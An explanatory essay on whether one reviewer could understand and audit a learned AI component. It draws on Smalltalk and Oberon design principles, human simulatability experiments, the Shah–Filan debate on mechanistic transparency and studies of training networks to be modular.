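# Can interpretability make learned AI components auditable by a single reviewer?

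## What does it mean for one person to understand a whole system?

The one-person standard requires that one person be able to understand a whole computer system, or a whole component of one. Software designers proposed it in the 1980s and 1990s for programs written by hand. Many systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Someone may have to audit these components, which means examining a system built by others and judging whether it meets stated requirements. Interpretability research tries to make learned components understandable to people. Whether its methods could let one reviewer understand such a component depends first on what "understand" means, and then on how much one person can follow.

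### Two statements from software design

Ingalls (1981) set out the most demanding form of this standard in *Design Principles Behind Smalltalk*. He worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto on Smalltalk, a combined programming language and working environment. His principle of "Personal Mastery" requires that a system meant to serve the creative spirit be "entirely comprehensible to a single individual". He argued that human potential shows itself in individuals, and that any barrier between a user and some part of the system, or any part the user cannot change, will eventually hinder creative expression. He called the principle "more social than technical" and drew design rules from it, including that a system should have as few unchangeable parts as possible.

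Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the programming language Pascal, made a similar demand. In *A Plea for Lean Software*, Wirth (1995) argued that programs had grown far larger than their usefulness justified, and he closed with nine lessons for designers. The fifth is that a system "should probably not be built" unless a single person understands all of it, or at least understands it "to a significant degree of detail". Wirth was arguing against the belief that complex systems need very large teams of programmers, and his sixth lesson is that communication problems grow with the size of the team.

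Wirth's working example was Oberon, a complete workstation system with its own file storage, network, compiler and editors, which he and Jürg Gutknecht designed and wrote within three years. Its core took up less than 200 kilobytes, and one book describes the entire system and includes all its source code. Wirth (1985) had already expressed this preference for understandable systems in his Turing Award lecture, where he recalled an early computer, the Bendix G-15, whose great attraction in retrospect was that "every detail of the machine was visible and could be understood".

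Ingalls's statement is stricter, since he wrote "entirely" where Wirth allowed "a significant degree of detail" and added a "probably". Ingalls was thinking of a user who wants to reshape the system, and Wirth of a designer who has to keep it coherent. An auditor is neither of these, and neither man was writing about audits or machine learning. Wirth's worry about what gets lost between people still matters to an auditor, but Ingalls's reason, creative freedom, hardly does.

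Even for ordinary software, the demand that one person understand the whole system met with resistance. Parnas (1996), in *Why software jewels are rare*, admired systems like Oberon but observed that their designers were usually free of the constraints of selling a product. Customers want more functions and a new system that opens their old files. Parnas thought that better design could often reconcile usefulness with elegance, and he passed on some rules from his engineering teachers: design before implementing, document the design, review the document, then review the implementation for consistency with it. These rules are closer to an audit than anything in Ingalls or Wirth, but they assume that the reviewer has a design to compare the product with.

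### Components that nobody wrote

A learned component usually has no such design for its inner workings. The most common kind today is the neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) uses a small one that recognises handwritten digits. An image of 28 by 28 pixels enters as 784 numbers. Each of the 32 units in the first layer multiplies each number by a separate weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A second layer of 32 units does the same with the first layer's results, and ten output units, one for each digit, do the same with the second layer's results. The largest output gives the answer. Training adjusts the weights, also known as parameters. This network has 784 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 26,432 of them, leaving aside a constant that each unit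 may add to its sum.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. For each example, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the right answer slightly more likely. With 60,000 training images, the small digit network reaches 96.7% accuracy on new images. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes the same procedure for large language models, which can have billions or even trillions of parameters and predict the next word of a text trillions of times during training.

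People choose a network's layout, its data and the goal of its training, but not its individual weights, so nobody wrote the rules that the finished component follows. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with a video game, where a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. He says that when an AI system summarises a document, its makers cannot explain precisely why it used one word rather than another. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built".

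Anyone who has the network can read every weight and record every intermediate result for any input, but, as Quanta Magazine points out, these numbers are of little help in predicting how a language model will respond to a new prompt. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines. After training, millions of weights hold what the network has learned. Researchers then have a complete description of the network, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt that they grasped how it worked.

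Their explanation is based on compression. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules that anyone can learn are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a comparably short list for the board game Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that most of what a capable network has to learn is at least as hard to compress as Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from any general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. A short account of such a network would have to leave out most of what it has learned. They offered this as a conjecture and allowed that someone might yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly. If they are right, though, the one-person standard would be hard to meet even with better tools.

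A network's weights are normally learned rather than written, but researchers at MIT reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can write out all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the arcade game Breakout, in one reply and without running any code. Only 815 of those weights differ from zero. Goworek and colleagues reproduced the result, and when they had two language models independently translate one of Astra's Breakout networks back into an ordinary program, both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. A reader can recover the plan behind that network, in which a few units compute where the ball will land and the next layer moves the paddle there. On handwritten digits, Astra's networks averaged only 49.6% accuracy, against 96.7% for trained networks and 82.0% for a crude procedure that compares each image with the average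 image of each digit. Written weights seem to work where somebody could have written a program anyway. Such a network is also not a learned component, because its weights were not learned from data.

### Three kinds of transparency

Mark Bernstein commented on his website that "understood" is "doing a lot of work" in Wirth's sentence, and wondered whether Shakespeare understood *Hamlet*. Early research on machine learning was vague in the same way. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three meanings of "transparent" as applied to models.

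Simulatability means that a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a step in a medical model might pick out all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is above 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, provably leads to a single best solution. Lipton wrote that no such guarantee was available for deep neural networks.

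Lillicrap and Kording regard the training code as the best-understood thing about a network, while Lipton finds the training opaque. These views are compatible because a person can follow each line of a procedure and still be unable to prove what it will produce.

Simulatability is the kind closest to Ingalls and Wirth, but its weakness is that it depends on the word "reasonable". Lipton concedes that this is subjective, though he adds that human abilities are so limited that the disagreement can span only several orders of magnitude. He also notes that the idea covers two quantities, the size of a model and the length of one calculation. These can differ greatly in a decision tree, a branching series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. A tree 20 questions deep can contain 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 questions, but any one case passes through only 20 of them.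 At one second per question, a reviewer could work out one result in 20 seconds but would need about twelve days without sleep to read the whole tree. In the digit network the two quantities are nearly equal, because practically every weight is used in every calculation.

Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently understandable, since a compact neural network may be easier to take in than a very deep decision tree or a very long list of rules. Explaining each parameter separately, as decomposability requires, can also mislead. In a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether old age is also an input, so an explanation that sounds obvious for one parameter may hold only when the others are present.

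Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the one-person standard to AI. Citing Lipton, he writes that a single person should be able to comprehend a "holistically interpretable" model in its entirety, and adds that in practice only relatively simple models qualify. He does not apply this test for every purpose, since a regulator may need an explanation of one particular decision, which does not require understanding the rest of the model.

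### Four things an auditor might mean

Lipton advises anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to define "interpretable" first. For an audit, we need to distinguish at least four candidate definitions. Here f(x) is the output that a component gives on input x.

An auditor who says she understands a component f may mean any of four things. She may mean that she can calculate f(x) by hand for any input x, which Lipton calls simulatability. She may mean that she can say what each part does, which is close to his decomposability. She may mean that she can predict roughly what f(x) will be for a new x without doing the arithmetic. Mittelstadt reports a similar definition, in which a model is interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict its outputs. Or she may mean that she can confirm one stated property, such as "for every permitted x, f(x) stays below the legal limit".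 Algorithmic transparency is not one of the four because it concerns how the component was produced, and the auditor is examining the finished component.

A very small example shows how the four relate. Suppose a hospital sorts its pneumonia patients with a tree of three questions:

- Is the patient over 65? If yes, the rating is high risk. If no, go on.
- Does the patient have asthma? If yes, the rating is low risk. If no, go on.
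- Does the patient take more than 30 breaths a minute? If yes, the rating is high risk. If no, it is low risk.

The tree is invented, but its strange second question resembles a real case. Lipton describes a model that learned from hospital records to predict death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The records did show this pattern, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment and so were less likely to die. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

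The rating is easy to calculate, since no patient needs more than three steps. For a 50-year-old without asthma who takes 34 breaths a minute, the answers are no, no and yes, so the rating is high risk.

The parts of the tree are also easy to understand, up to a point. Any reviewer can see that the asthma question gives a low rating to everyone with asthma who is not over 65. But she cannot learn from the tree why the question is there, because the reason lies in how a hospital once treated its patients. She would need to know some medicine to become suspicious, and would then have to check the records.

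The tree is small enough that a reviewer can predict its ratings from one rule: low ratings go to patients aged 65 or under who either have asthma or take no more than 30 breaths a minute. Predicting a rating is therefore almost the same as calculating it. How patients will fare once doctors start to rely on the ratings is a separate question, though Mittelstadt notes that people sometimes count such effects as part of a model's behaviour.

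Whether a reviewer can confirm a property by reading the tree depends on the property. She can see at a glance that no patient over 65 ever gets a low rating. She can also disprove the claim that asthma never lowers a patient's rating, because giving the 50-year-old asthma and changing nothing else drops his rating from high to low. But the hospital might also require that fewer than one in a hundred patients with a low rating die, and she can't confirm that by studying the tree because it depends on the patients. To check a requirement of this kind, she would need data on outcomes even if she understood the component perfectly.

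In larger components the four come apart. The owner of a tree with a million questions can calculate any single output and have no idea of the general pattern. A nurse who has seen thousands of ratings may predict the next one very well without ever having seen the tree, and be wrong about the rare cases. Some properties need almost no understanding. If a patient's sex is not among the inputs, then two patients who differ in nothing but sex will get the same rating, however large and tangled the component is. (Other inputs might still stand in for sex, which is a further property and harder to check.)

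An auditor seems to need more than confirmation of particular properties, even though an audit ends in a judgement on stated requirements. Somebody has to think of a property before anyone can check it, and a hospital that had never wondered about asthma would have written no requirement about it. A reviewer who reads the whole tree comes across the asthma question whether or not anyone told her to look. This is the best reason for wanting more than a list of confirmed properties, and it is strongest when the builders do not know what training has put into the component.

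### One reviewer or several

The argument for having one person understand the whole system is that separate reviewers can miss faults that lie between their parts. Suppose two reviewers divide the hospital's tree between them. One checks that the software applies the three questions correctly, and the other checks that the patient records are accurate. Both checks pass and both reviewers approve, but they miss the fault because it lies in the relation between the records and how the hospital uses the ratings. A reviewer who saw all of this would at least have had a chance to notice it. Wirth's remark about communication in large teams applies to reviewers as much as to programmers, although dividing the system cleanly into modules, which Ingalls also asked for, may reduce the problem.

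Responsibility is also clearer with a single reviewer. If ten people each vouch for a tenth of a component, it is hard to say who vouched for the whole.

Independence from the builder is perhaps the strongest consideration, although Ingalls and Wirth were mainly concerned with users and designers. When knowledge of a system is spread across the company that made it, an outside auditor has to piece it together from what employees tell her, so she relies on the people she is supposed to check. If she can understand the component on her own by examining it, she doesn't have to take anyone's word for it. Oberon meets this condition better than most systems because its source code is in a book that anyone can read, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on its two designers' understanding.

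However, one person has one set of blind spots. A statistician might approve the asthma question because the data support it. A physician would probably stop to examine it, but might not think to ask whether the records came from a single unusual hospital. A lone reviewer also has no colleague to object when she accepts a misleading explanation. Her feeling that she has understood the system is weak evidence that she has, and Lipton warns that explanations people tune to satisfy an audience can be plausible but misleading.

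These objections count much more against audits that only one person carries out than against the one-person standard, which requires that one person be able to understand the component but allows others to do so too. Two reviewers who have each understood the whole can compare their accounts, and a disagreement would show that at least one has misread something. However, every further reviewer has to repeat all of the reading, so a second check would take another minute for the hospital's tree and another twelve days for the tree with a million questions.

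## How large a model can one person follow by hand?

A reviewer would need twelve days to go through a tree with a million questions if she spent one second on each and made no mistakes. Real readers are slower and make mistakes. A few experiments have measured how well they do, and most of these test simulatability, a person's ability to work out a model's output step by step.

### Three kinds of model, run by hand

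Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people three small models to run: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. A logistic regression is a linear model that converts its total into a number between 0 and 1, and here a number above 0.5 meant "yes". The tree was a flow chart, and the other two were worksheets on which participants filled in the products and sums. They could use a search engine's calculator for the final conversion. The researchers trained all the models on artificial data so that nobody could answer from general knowledge.

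Participants first worked out the model's answer for one input. They then answered a "what if" question by saying what the model would answer if the input changed slightly. The table gives the share of correct answers among the 930 people who said they had really tried and who passed a simple addition test.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
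| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

On the original input, the network was not significantly harder to run by hand than the logistic regression. On the changed input, people did no better with the network than chance would explain. They had their earlier working in front of them and spent much less time on this second question, which Friedler and colleagues take as a sign that they were reasoning about the change rather than repeating the whole calculation. With the tree, this worked as well as calculating, but people apparently learned little from running the network once about how it would treat a similar input. An auditor might count either calculating an output or predicting one as understanding, but even with a very small network, people seem able to do the first without being able to do the second.

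The network's exact size is unclear. The paper's text describes one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) with three units, but its picture of the worksheet shows two such layers. With five inputs and a constant for each unit, the network would have 22 parameters with one hidden layer or 34 with two. Either way, it was roughly a thousandth the size of the digit network, which has 26,432 weights.

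Friedler and colleagues plotted the time people took but did not report averages for each type of model. People took noticeably longer with the neural network than with the other two models, and some runs lasted more than 30 minutes. The researchers suspect that people kept going because they feared losing their pay, and they conclude that neural networks are not simulatable when time is short.

They also wanted a measure that would predict difficulty across different types of model, and chose the number of runtime operations, the elementary steps a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. This count measures the length of one calculation, not the size of the model. In a tree, each question takes three operations: fetching the input value, checking whether the path has ended, and making the comparison. Reaching the end takes two more, so an answer five questions deep takes 17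 operations and one ten questions deep takes 32.

People took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy clearly fell as well, but only for trees, perhaps because the regressions and networks covered a narrower range of operation counts. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that people may struggle with anything above about 100 operations. They cannot tell whether the failures were due to the number of operations or to something about networks, because they tested no tree or regression of that length.

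### What slows a reader down

A count of operations treats every step as equally hard. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of complexity make explanations hardest to follow. They recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long on any question. Participants read short sets of rules about which food or medicine suited imaginary aliens, such as a rule that a calm alien should get dairy or vegetables. They then had to choose a suitable recommendation, check the system's recommendation, or decide whether changing one observation would change the verdict.

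New concepts slowed readers most. A rule set might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and use that word from then on. Increasing the number of such concepts from one to five added around 20 seconds to the time readers took to answer. Lengthening the rules added around 10 seconds, and repeating the same conditions in more rules added a few seconds at most.

The researchers had expected that naming a concept would save time compared with spelling it out wherever it occurred, but readers took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when the concept had a name. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) had found the same in an earlier study by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, in which 600 recruits only checked recommendations. They liken introducing a concept to naming the nodes of a neural network. If the comparison holds, labels for the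 parts of a large network add work for the reader, since each is one more thing to learn and look up. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, in which case better highlighting could remove the delay.

None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. That is weaker evidence of human ability than it sounds, because the researchers had excluded people who failed the practice questions and told the rest to put accuracy before speed. People made more errors, and usually took longer, when answering questions about a changed observation than when working out a recommendation.

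An auditor is likely to ask many such questions. Friedler and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer can check that the score is correct by running the model. To challenge it, the lawyer may also need to know whether the score would have been different if the client were of another race. People found this kind of question hardest in both studies.

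### Measured limits and asserted ones

Some authors have set a limit without running an experiment. In his master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, Honegger (2018) proposes that a person with normal cognition can simulate a linear regression with at most two variables, or a decision tree at most two questions deep with four possible results. He gives these as examples and does not claim that larger models are impossible to simulate. They would be too strict as an upper limit, because they would exclude the hospital's pneumonia tree, which is three questions deep. Friedler and colleagues put no limit on the depth of their trees, and their participants still ran them correctly 77% of the time. In the alien experiments, people coped with ten lines of rules.

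The difference comes partly from the task. Honegger argues that models soon exceed the short-term memory of a person trying to grasp the whole model at once. The participants in the experiments had the model in front of them and needed only the part that applied to their case. Short-term memory limits a reviewer much less when she can write down the intermediate results of a calculation than when she has to hold the whole model in mind.

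Size may also be a poor guide to difficulty. Lage and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people sometimes found larger models easier to understand. Friedler and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Lage's group used people's answers to find which measure of simplicity best predicts what people can follow. The best measure changed from one data set to the next. A rule such as "no more than 100 operations" would therefore need testing on the kind of component the auditor has to examine.

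For large networks, however, the exact limit hardly matters. Each weight in an ordinary network takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a single run takes about two operations per parameter. The digit network needs 52,864 operations for one image, which is nearly 15 hours of work at one operation per second. A language model repeats the process for every token, a word or piece of a word, that it reads or writes. With one billion parameters, which is small for such a model, one token takes two billion operations:

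2,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,557,600 seconds per year ≈ 63 years.

This estimate assumes that the reviewer works 24 hours a day, and it leaves out the steps in which the model relates tokens to one another. However, some models need less work because they use only part of their parameters for each token.

One operation per second is probably generous. A participant who spent 30 minutes on 100 operations averaged 18 seconds each, and at that pace the digit network would take 33 eight-hour working days. Someone who makes one mistake per thousand operations would also make about 53 mistakes per image. Many of them might not change the answer, but she would have no easy way of knowing which did.

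Two billion operations is about 20 million times the 100 at which participants seemed to struggle, so the exact meaning of Lipton's "reasonable time" doesn't matter here. If understanding a component means being able to calculate its outputs by hand, no single reviewer can understand a language model or, in practice, even the digit network.

### Following the model and missing its mistakes

A reviewer who can follow a component by hand still has to notice when it is wrong, and *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that seeing inside a model can make this harder. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York City apartments with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two facts about each apartment, its number of bathrooms and its floor area, or eight. Some people saw the model's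 weights, and others saw only its predicted price. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions nearly always gave the same rounded price, so that people's answers could differ only because of how the model looked to them.

The first experiment asked people to guess what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the two-input version came closest, as the researchers had expected. Seeing all eight weights did not help in the same way, and in a later analysis that group's guesses were the worst.

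The test also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, or $1.05 million for all three, which made its price far too high. All participants could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, but those who also saw the model's weights corrected the price less than those who saw the prediction without the weights. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national median gave the same result.

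Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. People who can predict the model's output well may also become attached to it, since they have just written down nearly the same number as their own guess. The third experiment fits both explanations. Participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth experiment, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of attachment, but visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model. This effect essentially disappeared when a message in red warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Distraction therefore seems to be at least part of the cause.

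For an auditor, this result matters more than how well people guessed the model's predictions. A reviewer who can reproduce every output still can't tell from that alone which outputs are wrong. To judge the component, she has to compare its output with something else, such as her knowledge of what a third bathroom adds to the value of a one-bedroom apartment. If studying the weights distracts her from that comparison, she may get worse at auditing the model even as she gets better at simulating it.

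Looking inside a model can still help an auditor. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by examining the weights to see how much the model added to the price for an extra bathroom, then working out when that would make the price wrong. They note that this analysis would have been harder with a hidden model. An audit looks more like their search for failures than like the participants' task of pricing one apartment after another. The experiments give an auditor some reason to write down her own expectation before she sees the model's answer, and to have unusual cases flagged for her.

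### Volunteers, experts and language models

In all of these studies, the researchers recruited members of the public online, some for as little as a dollar. The participants worked for minutes on unfamiliar models, with little more than a calculator. A professional auditor might have weeks, relevant training and software that runs the component for her. She would not need to do the arithmetic, so we can infer little from the experiments about how well she could explain a component's parts or find its faults with such tools. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that data scientists or experts in a field might behave differently, and that they tested one kind of model in one domain. Still, training would not shorten 63 years of arithmetic by much, and it is an open question whether experts would be distracted too.

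Experiments with experts are expensive, and some researchers now use language models in place of human subjects. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used them to compare ways of explaining text classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories (for example, biographies by profession). The explanations list concepts that a method has extracted from the classifier's internal activity. A language model reads a description of the task, with or without an explanation, and in most versions also sees examples of the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers on new texts. The explanation's score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

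With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, the researchers ran 24,560 combinations of data, classifier and explanation for about seven dollars. They repeated a smaller set with two other language models. The same extraction method ranked first with all three readers, and the rankings below it were broadly similar. When the categories had their real names, explanations made no measurable difference, apparently because GPT-4o-mini sorted the texts itself instead of using the explanations to predict the classifier's output. Explanations helped once the researchers replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Human subjects could undermine the test in the same way, by giving the category they think is right instead of the one the classifier would assign.

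Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved people would rank the methods in the same order. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) addresses the wider question of whether language models can stand in for human participants. It compares the answers of ten language models with the results of 12 human studies in cognition, strategic interaction and social psychology. Agreement in those fields would not settle whether language models can stand in for people reading a model, where much of the difficulty comes from human limits on memory, patience and attention. A language model can read a page of weighted concepts in seconds and does not tire. Its success suggests that an explanation contains enough information to predict a classifier, but a human reviewer might still be unable to use it.

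## Does dividing a system into parts bring it within one person's reach?

Nobody can run an ordinary operating system by hand either, yet engineers understand operating systems because they seldom have to think about a whole one at once. They divide it into parts and specify each part's interface, meaning what the part takes in and gives back. Once they have checked a part against its interface, they can use it without thinking about how it works inside.

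### Parts and interfaces

Ingalls designed Smalltalk on a principle of modularity, under which no component may depend on "the internal details of any other component". His example is adding 5 to a number. Computers store different kinds of numbers in different ways, so a central routine for addition would need to handle every kind, and anyone who invented a new kind would have to edit that routine. In Smalltalk, a program instead sends the number a request to add 5, and each kind of number has its own method for adding. Someone reading the program needs to know only that numbers accept the request.

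Ingalls gave an arithmetical reason for the rule: N components have roughly N² potential dependencies between them. With 100 components, each could depend on any of the other 99, which makes 9,900 possibilities. Suppose the designers sort the components into ten groups of ten, and each group deals with the others only through an interface. There are then 90 possible dependencies inside each group and 90 between groups:

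10 × 90 + 90 = 990.

The reader has a tenth as many relations to check and never has to consider more than 90 at a time. Dividing the system limits how much she must hold in mind at once and stops the work from growing with the square of the system's size, but she still has to read all 100 components, plus the descriptions of the ten groups.

Dividing a system into parts helps a reviewer much more when she has a single question than when she must review the whole system. Suppose 1,000 components form ten large units, each with ten smaller units of ten components. She can read ten descriptions at each level, choosing the relevant unit to look inside next. That takes 30 descriptions, whereas reading everything would take 1,110.

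Wirth's Oberon shows that dividing a system well can make it possible for one person to learn it. Its two designers built it in at most six person-years, and a reader can learn it part by part from its book, but she would learn almost nothing from a printout of the digit network's weights. Size can't explain that difference, because Oberon's core is less than twice the size of the network, whose weights take up about 106 kilobytes at four bytes each.

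Alex Flint says in *Search versus design* that designers build each part together with a simple and accurate "story" about it. A story is accurate if people can treat the part as being that simple without coming to harm or being surprised. A programmer who uses the database Postgres, for example, can think about tables and rows and ignore where the computer stores each bit. Flint calls a thing comprehensible only if its parts are also comprehensible, all the way down, and only a limited amount of "glue" joins them at each level. By this standard a car is comprehensible but a tree is not, even after centuries of study.

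### Does anyone understand a laptop?

In 2020, Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, started an online discussion about whether people could understand neural networks in this way. He wanted developers to be able to tell, before releasing an AI system, whether it could cause human extinction and might try to. He therefore thought networks should be "mechanistically transparent", meaning that their developers would understand the internal workings well enough to judge how a network would behave on any input. He hoped training could favour such networks with little loss of performance.

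Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought this would be incredibly difficult. He replied that he did not understand a laptop at a mechanistic level, despite a lot of training in computer science. A laptop should be easier to understand because it has three advantages that neural networks lack: its designers meant people to understand it, humanity as a whole knows how it works, and teachers have put great effort into explaining it.

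Filan answered that, as far as he knew, laptops were transparent to the companies that make them. Shah said he would be shocked if anyone could follow how a laptop loads a website down to the individual gates, the tiny logical switches in its chips. Filan did not think that was necessary. He said the makers need to understand the intermediate subsystems and how they combine almost completely, but can treat the gates as parts that fail at some small random rate. He added that no single person needs to understand all the neurons of a network, or even all of its intermediate subsystems. Shah then dropped the laptop example, which he had meant to show that mechanistic transparency is hard, not that it requires one person to understand everything.

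Both of them had therefore dropped the one-person standard, at least in Ingalls's strict form, even for a laptop. A lone auditor could still meet a weaker version by understanding the system at one level, going deeper into any part she doubted, and relying on other people's descriptions for the rest.

A commenter objected that Shah's argument proved too little. People almost never hold all the details of a complex system in mind at once, but they understand laptops component by component, and this mechanistic understanding is useful, for instance in debugging. Laptops also took many years of research to develop, and engineers might come to understand neural networks just as gradually.

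This led Shah to distinguish two plans that the discussion had conflated. In the first, developers train small networks that each do one thing, understand them, combine them into larger networks, understand those, and so on. Shah accepted that they would then understand the result the way laptop makers understand laptops, but he expected this method to be uncompetitive with training a whole network at once. In the second, developers train the whole network at once, with some pressure towards a modular structure, and try to understand it afterwards. Shah compared this to having to understand a laptop that "fell out of the sky one day" before anyone had made one. A reply suggested a mixture, in which developers train a moderately capable network whole, work out what its modules do, and use them in training a more capable one.

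An auditor starts work after the network is built, so what matters to her is what the builders can give her. If they assembled the network from parts they understood, she can check each part against its interface, much as Parnas wanted reviewers to check a program against its design. But she has to find the parts before she can check anything if the builders trained the network as a whole.

### What understanding costs as a network grows

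Shah also argued from cost. He guessed that researchers had by then spent about ten person-years trying to understand one image classifier, which comes to $2.5 million at $250,000 per person-year. Training such a classifier cost about $50, so trying to understand it had cost roughly 50,000 times as much, and the researchers had not quite finished. Shah acknowledged that including the cost of collecting data might reduce the ratio by a factor of ten, and that later efforts would benefit from the lessons of this one.

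If a larger network divides neatly into modules, Shah expected the effort of understanding it to grow in proportion to its size. He thought faster growth more likely, because people may find it hard to identify the modules even when they exist. Filan pointed out that the cost of training also grows faster than size. He relied on published measurements for language models, in which a model's error falls as N^(−0.08) when only its number of parameters N limits it, and as C^(−0.05) when only the cost of training C does. Setting the two equal gives

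C = N^(0.08/0.05) = N^1.6.

Filan was not sure that one may equate them like this, but Shah found the estimate reasonable.

The table applies it to Shah's figures. The last column assumes effort grows with the square of size, as Ingalls's potential dependencies do. Neither Shah nor Filan proposed that exact rate.

| Size of network | Cost of training | Understanding, if effort grows in proportion to size | Understanding, if effort grows with the square of size |
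|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $50 | 10 person-years | 10 person-years |
| 10 times larger | $2,000 | 100 person-years | 1,000 person-years |
| 100 times larger | $79,000 | 1,000 person-years | 100,000 person-years |
| 1,000 times larger | $3.2 million | 10,000 person-years | 10 million person-years |

Shah and Filan compared the cost of understanding a network with the cost of training it to see whether developers would pay for understanding. By that measure, proportional growth looks encouraging. The largest network in the table would cost about 800 times as much to understand as to train, down from 50,000 times.

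The one-person standard depends on the total labour, though, and 10,000 person-years is 250 working lives of 40 years each. That starting figure dates from an early stage of the research, and better methods would reduce the labour. If methods became 1,000 times more efficient, one person could understand the largest network in ten years if effort grew proportionally, but would need 10,000 years if it grew with the square. A single reviewer therefore needs clean division to have any chance with a large network, but unless the methods also improve enormously, she will still have to accept most of the parts without checking them.

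### Why trained networks have few clean parts

Designed systems have clean parts because their designers work to make them clean. Flint describes design as a loop in which engineers build something that works, reorganise it until each part has a simple description, then build again. Training, which he calls search, repeatedly adjusts the network to improve its performance but never reorganises it. A tangled network that gets the right answers scores as well as a tidy one, and tangled networks are far more common. Flint compares this to Python, where nearly all valid programs would be unreadable. Even if training started from a tidy network, he expects that almost any adjustment would make it less tidy unless something preserved its structure.

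Flint argues this from general principles and does not measure it. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), a later study that Filan worked on, measured one aspect. A network is clusterable if its neurons form groups with many connections within each group and few between groups. Trained networks were often more clusterable than networks with random weights, so training can produce some division even when it isn't designed to. But a group of well-connected neurons may not have a function that a person could describe.

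*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) conjectures another reason why artificial networks are less modular than brains: they have a symmetry that brains lack. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes neither what the network computes nor the usual training objectives. Training therefore doesn't favor placing neurons that work together near each other.

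Another obstacle is that a network can store more features (things a person could name, such as "cat" or "invoice") than it has neurons, by spreading each feature over several neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Single neurons therefore respond to unrelated things. If one neuron helps represent both cats and invoices, a reviewer who assigns it to the part that handles animals removes something from the part that handles documents. She would have to divide the network by features instead, but the network doesn't come with a list of them.

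In the 2020 discussion, one participant quoted Wei Dai's guess that a human-level system trained only for capability would have so many modules, and so many interactions between them, that no person or team could understand it. Filan was more hopeful, partly because few people had yet thought hard about how to train networks to be understandable.

### Training networks to be modular

Several groups have tried to divide neural networks into modules. Liu and colleagues gave neurons positions in space and penalised long connections, and obtained modular networks on many simple tasks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward, and adds ways to find the modules and work out what they do. No known method quickly finds the best grouping of neurons for every large network, so researchers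 use approximations, and an auditor can't be certain that her grouping is the best.

Another approach penalises connections between groups of neurons chosen in advance. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* reported that this penalty could promote clustering in small networks with little loss of accuracy. But Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, say that a later version lowers accuracy and fails to give the groups meaningful roles.

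Their own method makes modules compete. They trained an image classifier with 100 categories and divided one or two of its 512-unit layers into 4, 8 or 16 modules. For each image, only the most active module in a divided layer stays on. Training also encourages one module to respond much more strongly than the others to each image, and encourages all the modules to be used across the full set of images. Without encouragement to use all the modules, one can take over, because it learns from each image it handles and then responds more strongly to later ones.

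The classifier's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Related categories, such as different kinds of dog, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance, even though the training data didn't indicate which categories were related. When Rossigneux and Haroun left all modules on during training and switched some off only afterwards, the modules still looked specialised but had come to rely on each other. An auditor who sees a module respond to dogs therefore can't assume that it works independently of the others.

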